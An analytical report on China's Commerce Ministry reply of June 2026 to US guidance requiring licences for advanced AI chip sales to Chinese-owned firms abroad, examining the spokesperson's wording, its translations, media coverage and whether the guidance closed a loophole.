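# China's Ministry of Commerce response to US restrictions on AI chips for Chinese firms abroad, June 2026

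## US chip controls and US–China relations before June 2026

On Sunday 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the company itself operates in another country (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). On Thursday 4 June He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, responded to a question about the guidance at a regular press briefing, saying that Washington was abusing export controls and should correct its "erroneous practices", according to the state news agency Xinhua (Huang and Xie, *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"*, 2026).

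### Export controls and the two agencies

An export control bars a seller from sending a given item to a given place or buyer without a government licence. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to list controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Act also covers re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between parties inside one foreign country, so a server full of American chips stays under US rules after it arrives in Malaysia.

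US export controls determine both whether a seller needs a licence and how BIS treats the application. For some goods BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means officials start from refusal, and few sellers apply. For others it reviews applications case by case, weighing the buyer, the use and the safeguards. The guidance of 31 May covered who needs a licence, while a rule BIS issued in January 2026 covered how it treats applications.

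BIS places China in Country Group D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo, and this determines China's status under the chip rules. The rules treat Macau the same way.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is only partly a counterpart to BIS. Like BIS, it operates export controls, but it also runs China's trade policy, takes part in trade negotiations and speaks for the Chinese government when the US announces a trade measure. It complained about US licences on 4 June. Later that month it used its own export controls, and at a press conference on 25 June it explained why China had put ten US entities on its export restriction list (MOFCOM, 2026).

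### AI chips and Chinese computing capacity abroad

AI developers use large numbers of specialised chips to do research, train models and run them for customers, according to *AI Chip Users* by the research group Epoch AI. Training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using enormous quantities of data, ties up many chips at once for long periods. Answering a single request takes far less computation than training, but a popular product gets requests all day. A company short of chips has to limit both how much it trains models and how much it runs them for customers.

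Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, released the H100 and H200 as part of its Hopper generation. According to the think tank IFP, both have the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, but the H200 runs models faster because it has more and better memory. IFP also puts both at almost ten times the processing threshold in the US controls. The H20 is a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules at the time. The newer Blackwell generation includes the B200 and the flagship B300.

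News reports on the guidance, such as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), named Nvidia's Blackwell, its successor Rubin, and AMD's MI350x among the chips that may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries. Rubin was very unlikely to have reached them yet, because Nvidia said in its May 2026 quarterly filing that it expected to start shipping the platform in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year, which begins in late July 2026. In practice, the dispute in June was about Blackwell.

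Washington would not allow Nvidia's Blackwell chips into China, and Beijing wanted data centres there to favour domestic processors such as Huawei's. According to Asia Times, many Chinese firms therefore looked for Nvidia chips in Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators were also expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in 2026, as the business magazine Caixin reported in *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

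Other Chinese firms rent computing capacity abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, were training their most advanced models in Southeast Asia on capacity leased from non-Chinese operators. Those operators are based in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. In another case, reported by the Wall Street Journal and recounted by Asia Times, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers to process it. By March 2026, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, or some 36,000 B200 chips, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026), which also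 drew on the Wall Street Journal.

US export controls treat Chinese firms that buy chips abroad differently from those that rent access to them. The headquarters rule, which dates from November 2023, applies to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary if it buys Blackwell servers. It does not apply to a Chinese company that rents time on a Malaysian operator's servers, because that company buys no chips. BIS has long held that using a chip over a network is not in itself an export, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The guidance of 31 May did not close this gap, which TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) calls a central weakness of the American system.

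### What Washington let into China itself

The United States had recently loosened its controls on chip sales to China proper when the June 2026 dispute began, after some years of repeatedly changing the limits.

According to Nvidia's filing, the US government imposed licence requirements on the company's A100 and H100 chips for China in August 2022. It extended them to other chips, including the A800 and H800, in October 2023, and to the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer had customers for. In August 2025 the government began granting licences for the H20. Officials said they expected 15% or more of the revenue in return, though no published regulation included this requirement.

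The January 2026 rule covered more powerful chips. From 15 January, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it handles. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples that qualify. Blackwell chips do not qualify, and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* described the B200 as still "entirely off the table" for Chinese customers in May 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued in the BIS press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

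The conditions are heavy. An exporter has to certify that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers;
- total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received for use at home;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that no prohibited party gets access remotely;
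- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before each shipment.

The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them. This requirement is slightly at odds with the doctrine that remote access is not an export, and Morgan Lewis wondered whether it was the start of a policy change.

President Trump wanted the government to receive 25% of H200 chip sales to China, but US law does not permit a fee on exports, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj News as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). On 14 January the White House put a 25% tariff on imports of chips in the same performance class, with exemptions for most uses inside the United States. The tariff is collected when chips bound for China enter the country for the required laboratory test.

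The January rule eased review only for chips going from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies located elsewhere with a Chinese parent. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore, which would still face that presumption even for an H200. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. BIS's stated purpose in the rule was American leadership in AI. Morgan Lewis reads the exception as a guard against orders routed through third countries. That explains why BIS would not treat Singapore more leniently than Shanghai, but it is harder to see why it should justify treating Singapore more strictly, which is relevant to the ministry's later charge of discrimination.

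In February the US government began granting licences for small quantities of H200s. By mid-May it had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. Together the companies could buy about 750,000 chips. If the 50% condition is counted in units, Nvidia would have to ship about 1.5 million H200s to customers in the United States before it could supply that many. No chips had been delivered, and Beijing had discouraged the purchases for reasons related to its own limits on American hardware. Nvidia had made $4.6 billion from Hopper data centre products shipped to China in the quarter to April 2025. It shipped none in the same quarter a year later, and its 20 May forecast for the next quarter also assumed no revenue from data centre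 processors in China (Nvidia 2026).

### The truce of autumn 2025

The two governments were meanwhile observing a truce. Their negotiators had settled its terms in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. Chinese officials call the deal the Kuala Lumpur joint arrangement, while English-language commentary often names it after Busan.

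The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the deal. China would suspend the export controls on rare earths that it had announced on 9 October, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain. The United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points and keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026. It would also suspend for one year the affiliates rule, which extends restrictions on a blacklisted company to any firm in which it owns at least half.

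The affiliates rule and the headquarters rule both apply to companies because of who owns them. The affiliates rule covers a company whose owner is on a US blacklist, while the headquarters rule covers one whose ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country, blacklisted or not. The truce suspended the affiliates rule. The headquarters rule appears neither in the White House list of suspended measures nor in the ministry's summary, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu published in May 2026 as *商务部美大司负责人解读中美经贸磋商初步成果* (a ministry official's explanation of the first results of the trade talks). The ministry's list is open-ended, so the omission does not quite prove that the headquarters rule stayed in force, but the guidance of 31 May did not break any commitment in the published terms.

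The Chinese side of the truce had not worked as described either. The White House said in 2025 that the general licences amounted to a de facto removal of the controls China had imposed since 2023. But in May 2026 the White House was still reporting American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and China's Ministry of Commerce was still describing how it reviewed licence applications for civilian use.

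### The Beijing summit and the trade council

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by a US president since 2017. The trade teams had met in South Korea on 12 and 13 May to prepare. The guidance on chips came 16 days after the visit ended.

The United States and China announced a Board of Trade, which English versions of the Chinese statements sometimes call a trade council, and a parallel body for investment. They described the Board of Trade differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gives it the task of managing trade in "non-sensitive goods" and does not mention tariff cuts. MOFCOM (2026) said in a statement of 16 May that the two sides had agreed in principle to use the council to cut tariffs on products of equivalent value. On 20 May the ministry gave a figure of $30 billion or more on each side,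 which also appears in Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry elaborates on outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade consultations* (2026). Neither the White House text nor the ministry's longer explanation of 20 May mentions AI chips. If "non-sensitive" has its usual meaning, AI chips would fall outside the board's work.

The Chinese ministry had much to gain from continuing this process. In February the US Supreme Court had ruled that the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law were unlawful, and Washington had opened new investigations in order to impose replacement tariffs. The ministry wanted an assurance that the replacements would not exceed the level agreed in Kuala Lumpur, and it wanted to extend the truce beyond 10 November. Trump said after the summit that he had not discussed an extension with Xi, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards,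 China Says* (2026).

At the 4 June briefing, reporters asked He Yongqian about chips, an American proposal for extra tariffs over forced labour, and the tariff cuts, which the US Trade Representative's office had also raised by then. The spokesperson rejected the forced-labour tariffs, but said that the proposed cuts would be "a correct step" by the United States and that the two teams would settle the details as soon as possible. On 25 June, MOFCOM (2026) said only that the teams would hold further consultations.

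## What the ministry said on 4 June 2026

He Yongqian's reply on chips at the Thursday briefing was three sentences long in Chinese. According to a partial, machine-translated transcript in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Commerce*, she began by telling reporters she had nothing to announce. The state broadcaster CCTV then asked about events to promote imports, and Phoenix TV asked about trade with Brazil, before chips came up.

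The ministry also publishes written comments, which its English website lists as "Spokesman's Remarks", separately from answers at press conferences. These also take the form of a question and an answer, but no reporter has to be present, so the ministry can choose the subject and the day. It published such remarks in October 2025, after the US Commerce Department added more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and in April 2026, after a US House committee passed the MATCH Act, an export control bill. The ministry addressed the US guidance at its weekly briefing instead, which may mean that it gave the matter lower priority. The answer is still official, and its wording is so close to that of the written remarks that He Yongqian had probably prepared it.

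There is little doubt about what she said. Huang and Xie, reporting for Xinhua, quote the whole reply, and CCTV's *US abuse of export control impacts global semiconductor industry chain* (2026) shows her saying all of it except the opening sentence.

### The answer clause by clause

| Chinese | English | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 我们注意到有关情况 | We have noted the situation. | acknowledgement |
| 近年来美方不断以国家安全为由滥用出口管制 | In recent years the US side has kept abusing export controls on grounds of national security, | accusation |
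| 严重损害中国企业正当权益 | seriously harming Chinese companies' legitimate rights and interests, | harm to Chinese firms |
| 严重破坏国际经贸秩序 | seriously damaging the international economic and trade order, | harm to the trading system |
| 严重冲击全球半导体产业链供应链稳定 | and seriously shaking the stability of the world's chip industry and supply chains. | harm to the chip industry |
| 中方对此一贯反对 | China has always opposed this. | position |
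| 中方敦促美方尽快纠正错误做法 | China urges the US side to correct its erroneous practices as soon as possible, | demand |
| 停止对华歧视性措施 | to stop discriminatory measures against China, | demand |
| 维护全球产业链供应链稳定 | and to safeguard the stability of global industrial and supply chains. | demand |

The ministry opened with a stock sentence, and its remarks of October 2025 and April 2026 begin in nearly the same way. Xinhua's reporters left the sentence out of their first short item on the briefing, published at 15:08 Beijing time.

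He Yongqian's accusation covered export controls as a whole over "recent years". She did not mention the guidance, BIS or 31 May. The phrase "regulatory loopholes", preceded by "so-called", comes from the reporters' description of the question. On a strict reading, she blamed the three harms on years of American policy and did not say how much the guidance had added to them.

She complained that the controls were unfair and damaging, but did not name any treaty, World Trade Organization rule or American law that they might break. She described the rights of Chinese companies as 正当 ("legitimate" or "proper"). Chinese officials sometimes add 合法 ("lawful"), as a foreign ministry spokesperson did on 9 June, but she did not.

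She demanded that Washington stop "discriminatory measures", though she had not said earlier that the American measures discriminate against China. She also said that American policy had shaken the chip industry's supply chains, but her last demand was for Washington to protect global supply chains in general.

With the missing steps filled in, the reply amounts to this argument:

1. The United States restricts exports on security grounds that do not justify the restrictions.
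2. The restrictions seriously harm Chinese companies, the trading order and chip supply chains.
3. They treat China worse than other countries without good reason.
4. The guidance of 31 May is one more restriction of this kind.
5. Washington should therefore correct its practices, end the discrimination and keep supply chains stable.

He Yongqian never stated the fourth step, but her reply would not answer the question without it. The step is also open to challenge. Lawyers regard the guidance as more of a clarification than a new curb, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. If they are right, her complaint is about a rule that had been in force since 2023. That would not defeat her complaint, which was about years of policy, but it would make the guidance poor evidence that the abuse was growing.

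The ministry's argument depends mostly on its first step. Every export control harms the buyers it keeps goods from, so the losses of Chinese companies do not show that Washington has abused its powers. Any system that sorts buyers by country also treats some countries worse than others. The United States can admit much of the harm and unequal treatment and still defend the chip controls if the security case for them is sound, but both charges become much stronger if that case is a cover for commercial rivalry.

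### The English versions

Most reports picked out the phrase 错误做法. 错误 means "mistaken" or "wrong", and 做法 means a way of doing things. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) uses "erroneous practices" in both headline and text. *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "wrong practices", while CCTV translated the phrase as "wrongdoings". Xinhua's French report, *L'abus des contrôles à l'exportation par les Etats-Unis perturbe les chaînes industrielles* (2026), refers simply to errors that the ministry wanted the United States to correct.

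These English versions all translate the same Chinese words from the same answer, though they differ in tone. "Erroneous" suggests a mistake in reasoning, while "wrongdoings" suggests guilt. GMT8 Press uses both "wrong practices" and "wrongdoings" in a single article. The phrase also isn't a guide to what Beijing will do next. It hardly changes between a bare protest and a protest with penalties attached, so a reader has to look at the sentences around it. On 9 June, speaking about American blacklists of Chinese companies, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian used the same four characters and then added that China would take "necessary measures", according to National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. On 25 June, when MOFCOM (2026) explained its countermeasures over one such blacklist, its English text used "wrongful practices".

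Translators also differed over 以国家安全为由, which literally means "giving national security as the reason". Xinhua's English text has "in the name of national security", which leaves open whether the reason is sincere. Global Times and CCTV have "under the pretext of", which means Washington's reason is insincere. Their version is defensible, since she went straight on to the word 滥用, "abuse", and someone who abuses a power on security grounds presumably doesn't have good security grounds. But she did not use 借口, a blunter Chinese word for a pretext. She used the same 以…为由 construction in her answer on forced-labour tariffs.

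### What He Yongqian left out

He Yongqian announced no countermeasure and did not threaten one. She gave no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". In April, when the MATCH Act had only passed a committee, the ministry said it would monitor the bill and assess its effects. She made no such commitment on 4 June, although BIS was already enforcing the measure in question.

She objected to American controls affecting semiconductors but did not describe Washington's new guidance. She did not mention licences, headquarters, parent companies or foreign subsidiaries, and named no chip and no country where Chinese firms run data centres. She therefore neither accepted nor disputed the American position that the licence requirement already existed.

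She also did not mention the agreements between the two leaders, or say that the guidance breached the truce of autumn 2025 or the spirit of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This fits the published terms of the truce, which did not cover the headquarters rule. In her answer on tariffs at the same briefing, she relied on the consensus that the two trade teams had reached, so she was not avoiding the negotiations altogether.

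On 4 June the ministry did not repeat its October 2025 accusation that the United States exercises "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that it applies its own law to people and companies outside its territory. This omission is harder to explain, because the accusation would suit the guidance better than most American measures. A licence requirement on a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia is a very clear example of such jurisdiction. The ministry also dropped its complaint, made in both October and April, that Washington "overstretches" the concept of national security. It did not claim that Chinese chipmakers would benefit from the controls, as Global Times had argued in a commentary on 1 June.

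The ministry's answer was only three sentences long, so most of these omissions prove little by themselves. The lack of a threat over the guidance is better evidence, because a threat would have taken only one more sentence, as Lin Jian's remark on 9 June shows.

### The other answers at the briefing

He Yongqian spoke most warmly of the United States when she discussed tariffs. Washington had published a list of Chinese goods on which it might cut tariffs, with industrial and consumer products to come first, and had asked for comments, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 8 June. She said the Board of Trade would discuss a framework for equal cuts on both sides, which would help stabilise and expand trade. Her phrase "a correct step" used the word 正确 ("correct"), the opposite of the word for "erroneous" in her chip answer. She used "as soon as possible" in both answers, first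 to urge Washington to correct itself and then when talking about settling the details of the tariff cuts.

She was firm about proposed US tariffs over forced labour, but more conciliatory than she was about chips. After an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, the Trump administration had proposed extra duties of 10% or 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, including China and Hong Kong. She said China opposed all unilateral restrictions, including those that the United States justifies by alleging forced labour, but she also urged Washington to meet China halfway and work with it to keep trade relations stable. All three demands in her answer on chips were for the United States to carry out, and she did not propose any joint work or talks.

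The ministry had good reason to keep the chip reply from disturbing the tariff talks, which may explain why its answers differed. It may also have seen nothing new in the guidance and used its usual phrases. Her words alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Much of the rest of the briefing covered topics unrelated to the United States. She told Phoenix TV about a meeting on 1 June between the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and Brazil's foreign minister. She told CCTV that the ministry would hold more than 100 "Export to China" events in 2026, with its first events abroad in Belarus on 7 June and Germany on 11 June.

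Another reporter asked her about beef. Australian beef imports had reached 90% of their annual quota by 1 June. Once a country fills its quota, importers pay an extra 55% tariff from the third day. She said the measure was meant to help Chinese producers through a difficult period, not to restrict normal trade, and that the authorities published notices as each quota filled, for transparency. China thus defended one trade restriction at the briefing where it condemned American ones, although a tariff on beef above a quota is very different from a ban on unlicensed chip sales.

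CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, also reported that the ministry had rejected a study of Chinese industrial subsidies by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The ministry argued that the study's definitions were vague and its sample biased, and that Chinese subsidies complied with World Trade Organization rules. Its criticism of the OECD's methods was more specific than He Yongqian's comments on the American guidance.

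### The foreign ministry that week

China's foreign ministry holds its own press conferences on working days, and its spokespeople often comment on American measures. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 2, 2026* contains no question about the guidance, and neither do the transcripts for 3, 4 and 5 June. The only other briefing that week was Lin Jian's on Monday 1 June, which opened with a question about Foreign Minister Wang Yi's visit to Canada.

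Reporters did ask about related subjects. On 3 June Reuters and Bloomberg asked about the forced-labour tariffs, and Mao Ning replied that there was no forced labour in China and that nobody gained from a trade war. AFP asked about a European Union plan to depend less on foreign technology, which included new rules on chips. When CCTV asked on 5 June about the AI race between China and the United States, Mao Ning did not use the opportunity to criticise the chip controls. She said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for its development and promoted a conference that China would host in Shanghai in July.

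From 2 to 5 June, the Commerce Ministry's three sentences were the only response to the guidance at either ministry's press briefings. Beijing did not have several spokespeople repeat the protest, as a government can do to draw more attention to it.

### How news outlets presented the reply

State media emphasised the harm to the world over the harm to Chinese companies. He Yongqian had named Chinese companies first, but Xinhua's first headline, its English headline and CCTV's headline were all about the damage to global chip supply chains. This emphasis turns a complaint about Chinese firms' access to Nvidia chips into one that other countries might share. Beijing News reprinted the first Xinhua item within half an hour, and Xinhua also published the reply in French, Russian, Arabic and, the next morning, Korean. In Malaysia, where many of the data centres in dispute are, Business Today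 ran Xinhua's English text under its own headline, *China Accuses US Of Undermining Global Semiconductor Supply Order* (2026).

News outlets differed on how strong the reply was. CGTN called it "sharp remarks". *China firmly opposes US' unilateral restrictive measures* (Zhong, 2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, led with the forced-labour tariffs, put chips second and said the spokesperson had "reiterated" a longstanding position. Zhong's description fits the text better, since every phrase in the reply is general and several had appeared in earlier statements. Bloomberg Law's *China Says US Harms Global Semiconductor Supply Chain Stability* (2026), out by 15:31 Beijing time, summarised the chip reply, the tariffs and Brazil in a few lines.

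He Yongqian had not described the guidance, so journalists described it themselves, and some adopted the American description that she had avoided endorsing. Caixin's *Business Brief (June 5)* (2026) reported that the guidance "would close a loophole", without the "so-called". CGTN referred more cautiously to a "purported mechanism" by which foreign subsidiaries had obtained Blackwell chips. The Shenzhen officials' trade bulletin of 8 June listed the guidance as a "new rule" (新规), while the lawyers in Liu's article considered it mostly a clarification of an existing rule.

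## Whether the guidance closed a loophole or restated a rule

Each description of the guidance, as a "new rule", a clarification or the closing of a loophole, implies something different about what Chinese companies could lawfully buy abroad before 31 May. If there was a loophole, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could lawfully buy Blackwell servers without a licence, even if the US government disliked the sale. If there was a gap in enforcement, the sale was illegal but BIS did not pursue it. If the rules were ambiguous, a careful exporter could not tell from the regulations and BIS's public statements whether the sale needed a licence.

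"Ambiguity" is the best word for what the guidance addressed. The licence requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, so the law itself had no loophole. But in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule that by then contained the requirement, and it did not explain for more than a year that it had not meant to exempt Chinese companies abroad.

### How the rules classify chips

American export rules give every controlled product a code. BIS lists advanced chips under 3A090, and computers and assemblies containing them under 4A090. The suffix ".a" marks the most powerful chips, and ".b" marks weaker ones that BIS still controls. Some servers already have another code, for instance because of their encryption, and BIS uses a ".z" entry for these if they contain controlled chips.

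Blackwell chips are ".a" items. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covers ".a" chips and all advanced computing items that contain them. A seller therefore can't avoid the license requirement by building the chip into a server with a different code.

### One order at four dates

Suppose a Chinese technology company's subsidiary in Malaysia orders Blackwell servers for a data centre there. Neither the parent nor the subsidiary is on a US blacklist, and the servers will stay in Malaysia.

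In October 2023 the exporter needed no licence and had no reason to think otherwise. Nvidia had not yet released Blackwell, so this first order has to be for servers with older chips of the same class. BIS then required licences for such chips only when they were going to China or Macau. But the exporter had to ship before 17 November, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October, took effect. The date of the export, not the date of the order, determines which rule applies.

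BIS added more destinations in the new rule, though not Malaysia, and wrote the headquarters rule into § 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations. An exporter now needed a licence even for a shipment to Malaysia if it knew the buyer had a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise undermine the controls by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training AI models there. The Malaysian order is the kind of sale BIS wanted to control.

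An exporter who received the order in 2024 therefore needed a licence, and probably would not have got one, because BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. The only excuse for shipping without one was not knowing about the parent company, and that excuse was narrow because "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable.

The legal basis changed in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send ".a" items to any country, whoever the buyer was. BIS put this requirement in § 742.6. The current text, in the eCFR's *Regional stability*, applies "to or within any destination worldwide" and does not mention headquarters. The requirement covered every foreign buyer, so a separate test for Chinese buyers was redundant, which is presumably why BIS removed the ".a" items from §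 744.23. The amended section, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, still has a headquarters test, but only for ".b" items and high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with these changes.

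On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration dropped the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) stated that Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised to formalize the rescission by regulation and issue a replacement rule later. The announcement did not mention the headquarters rule.

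Now suppose the order for Blackwell servers arrives in late 2025. Section 744.23 contains a headquarters test but no longer lists Blackwell. Blackwell does appear in § 742.6, but BIS has said it won't enforce the requirement there. Someone who read only these texts could conclude that the subsidiary was free to buy the servers.

That conclusion would have been risky. It meant that a Chinese subsidiary needed a licence for the weaker ".b" chips but not for Blackwell, a result that no official trying to restrain Chinese AI could have wanted. Kessler had also promised in the same announcement to keep the technology "out of the hands of our adversaries".

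Several law firms had also warned their clients. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told them in May of that year that BIS would still require licences for companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent. O'Melveny wrote that exporters could continue shipping to places such as Singapore without extra reviews, but that the 2022 and 2023 restrictions remained. Morrison Foerster also advised, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, that the older chip controls had not changed.

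Not all the lawyers were certain that the headquarters rule was still in force for ".a" items. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* called this "likely", citing § 744.23(a)(3), from which BIS had removed those items in January. The firm's advice therefore assumed that the old wording came back when BIS shelved the new rule, although nobody had restored it to the published regulations.

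An exporter in late 2025 could reasonably have been unsure whether it needed a licence, but it had no good reason to be confident that it didn't. The sensible course was to ask BIS or apply for one.

An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company because the US Commerce Department had already imposed a licence requirement on it by letter (Freifeld and Potkin, 2026). If that account is accurate, the guidance restated an existing rule for Nvidia's own exports. The question remains open for the server makers and resellers that buy Nvidia's chips and sell them on, since a letter to one company doesn't bind the others.

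By June 2026 there was no longer any doubt that the exporter needed a licence for the Malaysian order, whether or not it knew who owned the buyer.

### What BIS decided on 31 May

BIS said in the guidance that it was still enforcing the November 2023 requirement for ".a" items. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it.

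In practice, BIS now enforces only part of a worldwide licence requirement. § 742.6 still requires a licence to send a Blackwell server to a company in Malaysia whether its owner is Malaysian or Chinese, but BIS enforces the requirement only in the Chinese-owned case. The distinction comes from BIS's enforcement policy and does not appear in the paragraph BIS says it is enforcing.

In 2026 the agency also described its earlier announcement in narrower terms than it had used at the time, writing that it had declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". In 2025 it had complained about "new requirements", but Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule was not limited to those. An exporter who took the instruction literally had some excuse for thinking that none of the rule would be enforced.

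The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had examined the same announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO concluded in its 12 May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until the Commerce Department finishes rescinding it. The department had told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the department's refusal to enforce the rule was so general that the refusal itself counted as a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

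This is strong evidence against a loophole. The regulations required a licence for every ".a" shipment abroad, so the late-2025 order needed one on either view of the headquarters rule. But the decision did little to help exporters. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, and that its finding added to the confusion.

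BIS could have ended the confusion earlier by issuing the regulation it had promised. It sent a draft final rule to the White House's regulatory office on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It had not issued a replacement by 5 June.

The guidance left at least one question open. The regulations refer to a buyer's "ultimate parent company", and exporters have wondered since 2023 whether a buyer can have more than one, as a joint venture between a Chinese and a Malaysian group might. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not answer this and may have prolonged the argument by writing "ultimate parent companies" at one point.

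### Why people still called it a loophole

Talk of a loophole had spread through Washington before BIS acted. An unsigned paper dated Friday 29 May warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", and BIS posted its guidance that Sunday. Freifeld and Potkin wrote that the Commerce Department had "created the opening" when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the loophole had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a licence, very likely "at scale". A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the bureau was only clarifying requirements that had been in place since 2023.

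Reuters correctly identified who caused the problem and was careful not to overstate its size. The early version of its story, carried by NTD, refers to a "potential loophole", which is a weaker claim than McGuire's. But some commentators confused a gap that existed in practice with permission under the law.

In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, Jack Burnham wrote that the department had produced a loophole and that American firms appeared to have "illicitly sold" chips to Chinese ones. If the sales were illicit, they did not go through a loophole in the usual sense. BIS also did not admit a failure to enforce, despite the headline. Burnham's better point is that the department never told exporters whether the licence requirement still applied after May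 2025.

The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* went further, describing officials' concern that Chinese companies had bought the chips "legally and without a licence". The companies may well have bought them without a licence, but calling the purchases legal seems inconsistent with the text of § 742.6.

Trade lawyers mostly wrote of ambiguity or confusion instead. Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance "closes an ambiguity" left by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" that could have led companies to violate the rules inadvertently. Lawyers who advise exporters have a reason to be cautious, because a client who applies for an unnecessary licence loses less than one who ships illegally. But several firms gave much the same advice in 2025, before the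 dispute over the guidance, so they were not simply adopting BIS's account.

There may also have been a gap in enforcement. If Chinese subsidiaries did buy Blackwell chips on a large scale, BIS failed to stop sales that its own regulations prohibited without a licence. The term is imperfect, because it implies that BIS ignored violations of a rule everyone understood, and the hedged legal advice of 2025 shows that the rule was less clear than that.

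McGuire also pointed to a separate problem. Reuters reported that, with the AI Diffusion Rule shelved, chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that the high-end AI chips they produced were not for Chinese front companies. The BIS guidance of 31 May concerned who may receive finished chips and did not address those checks.

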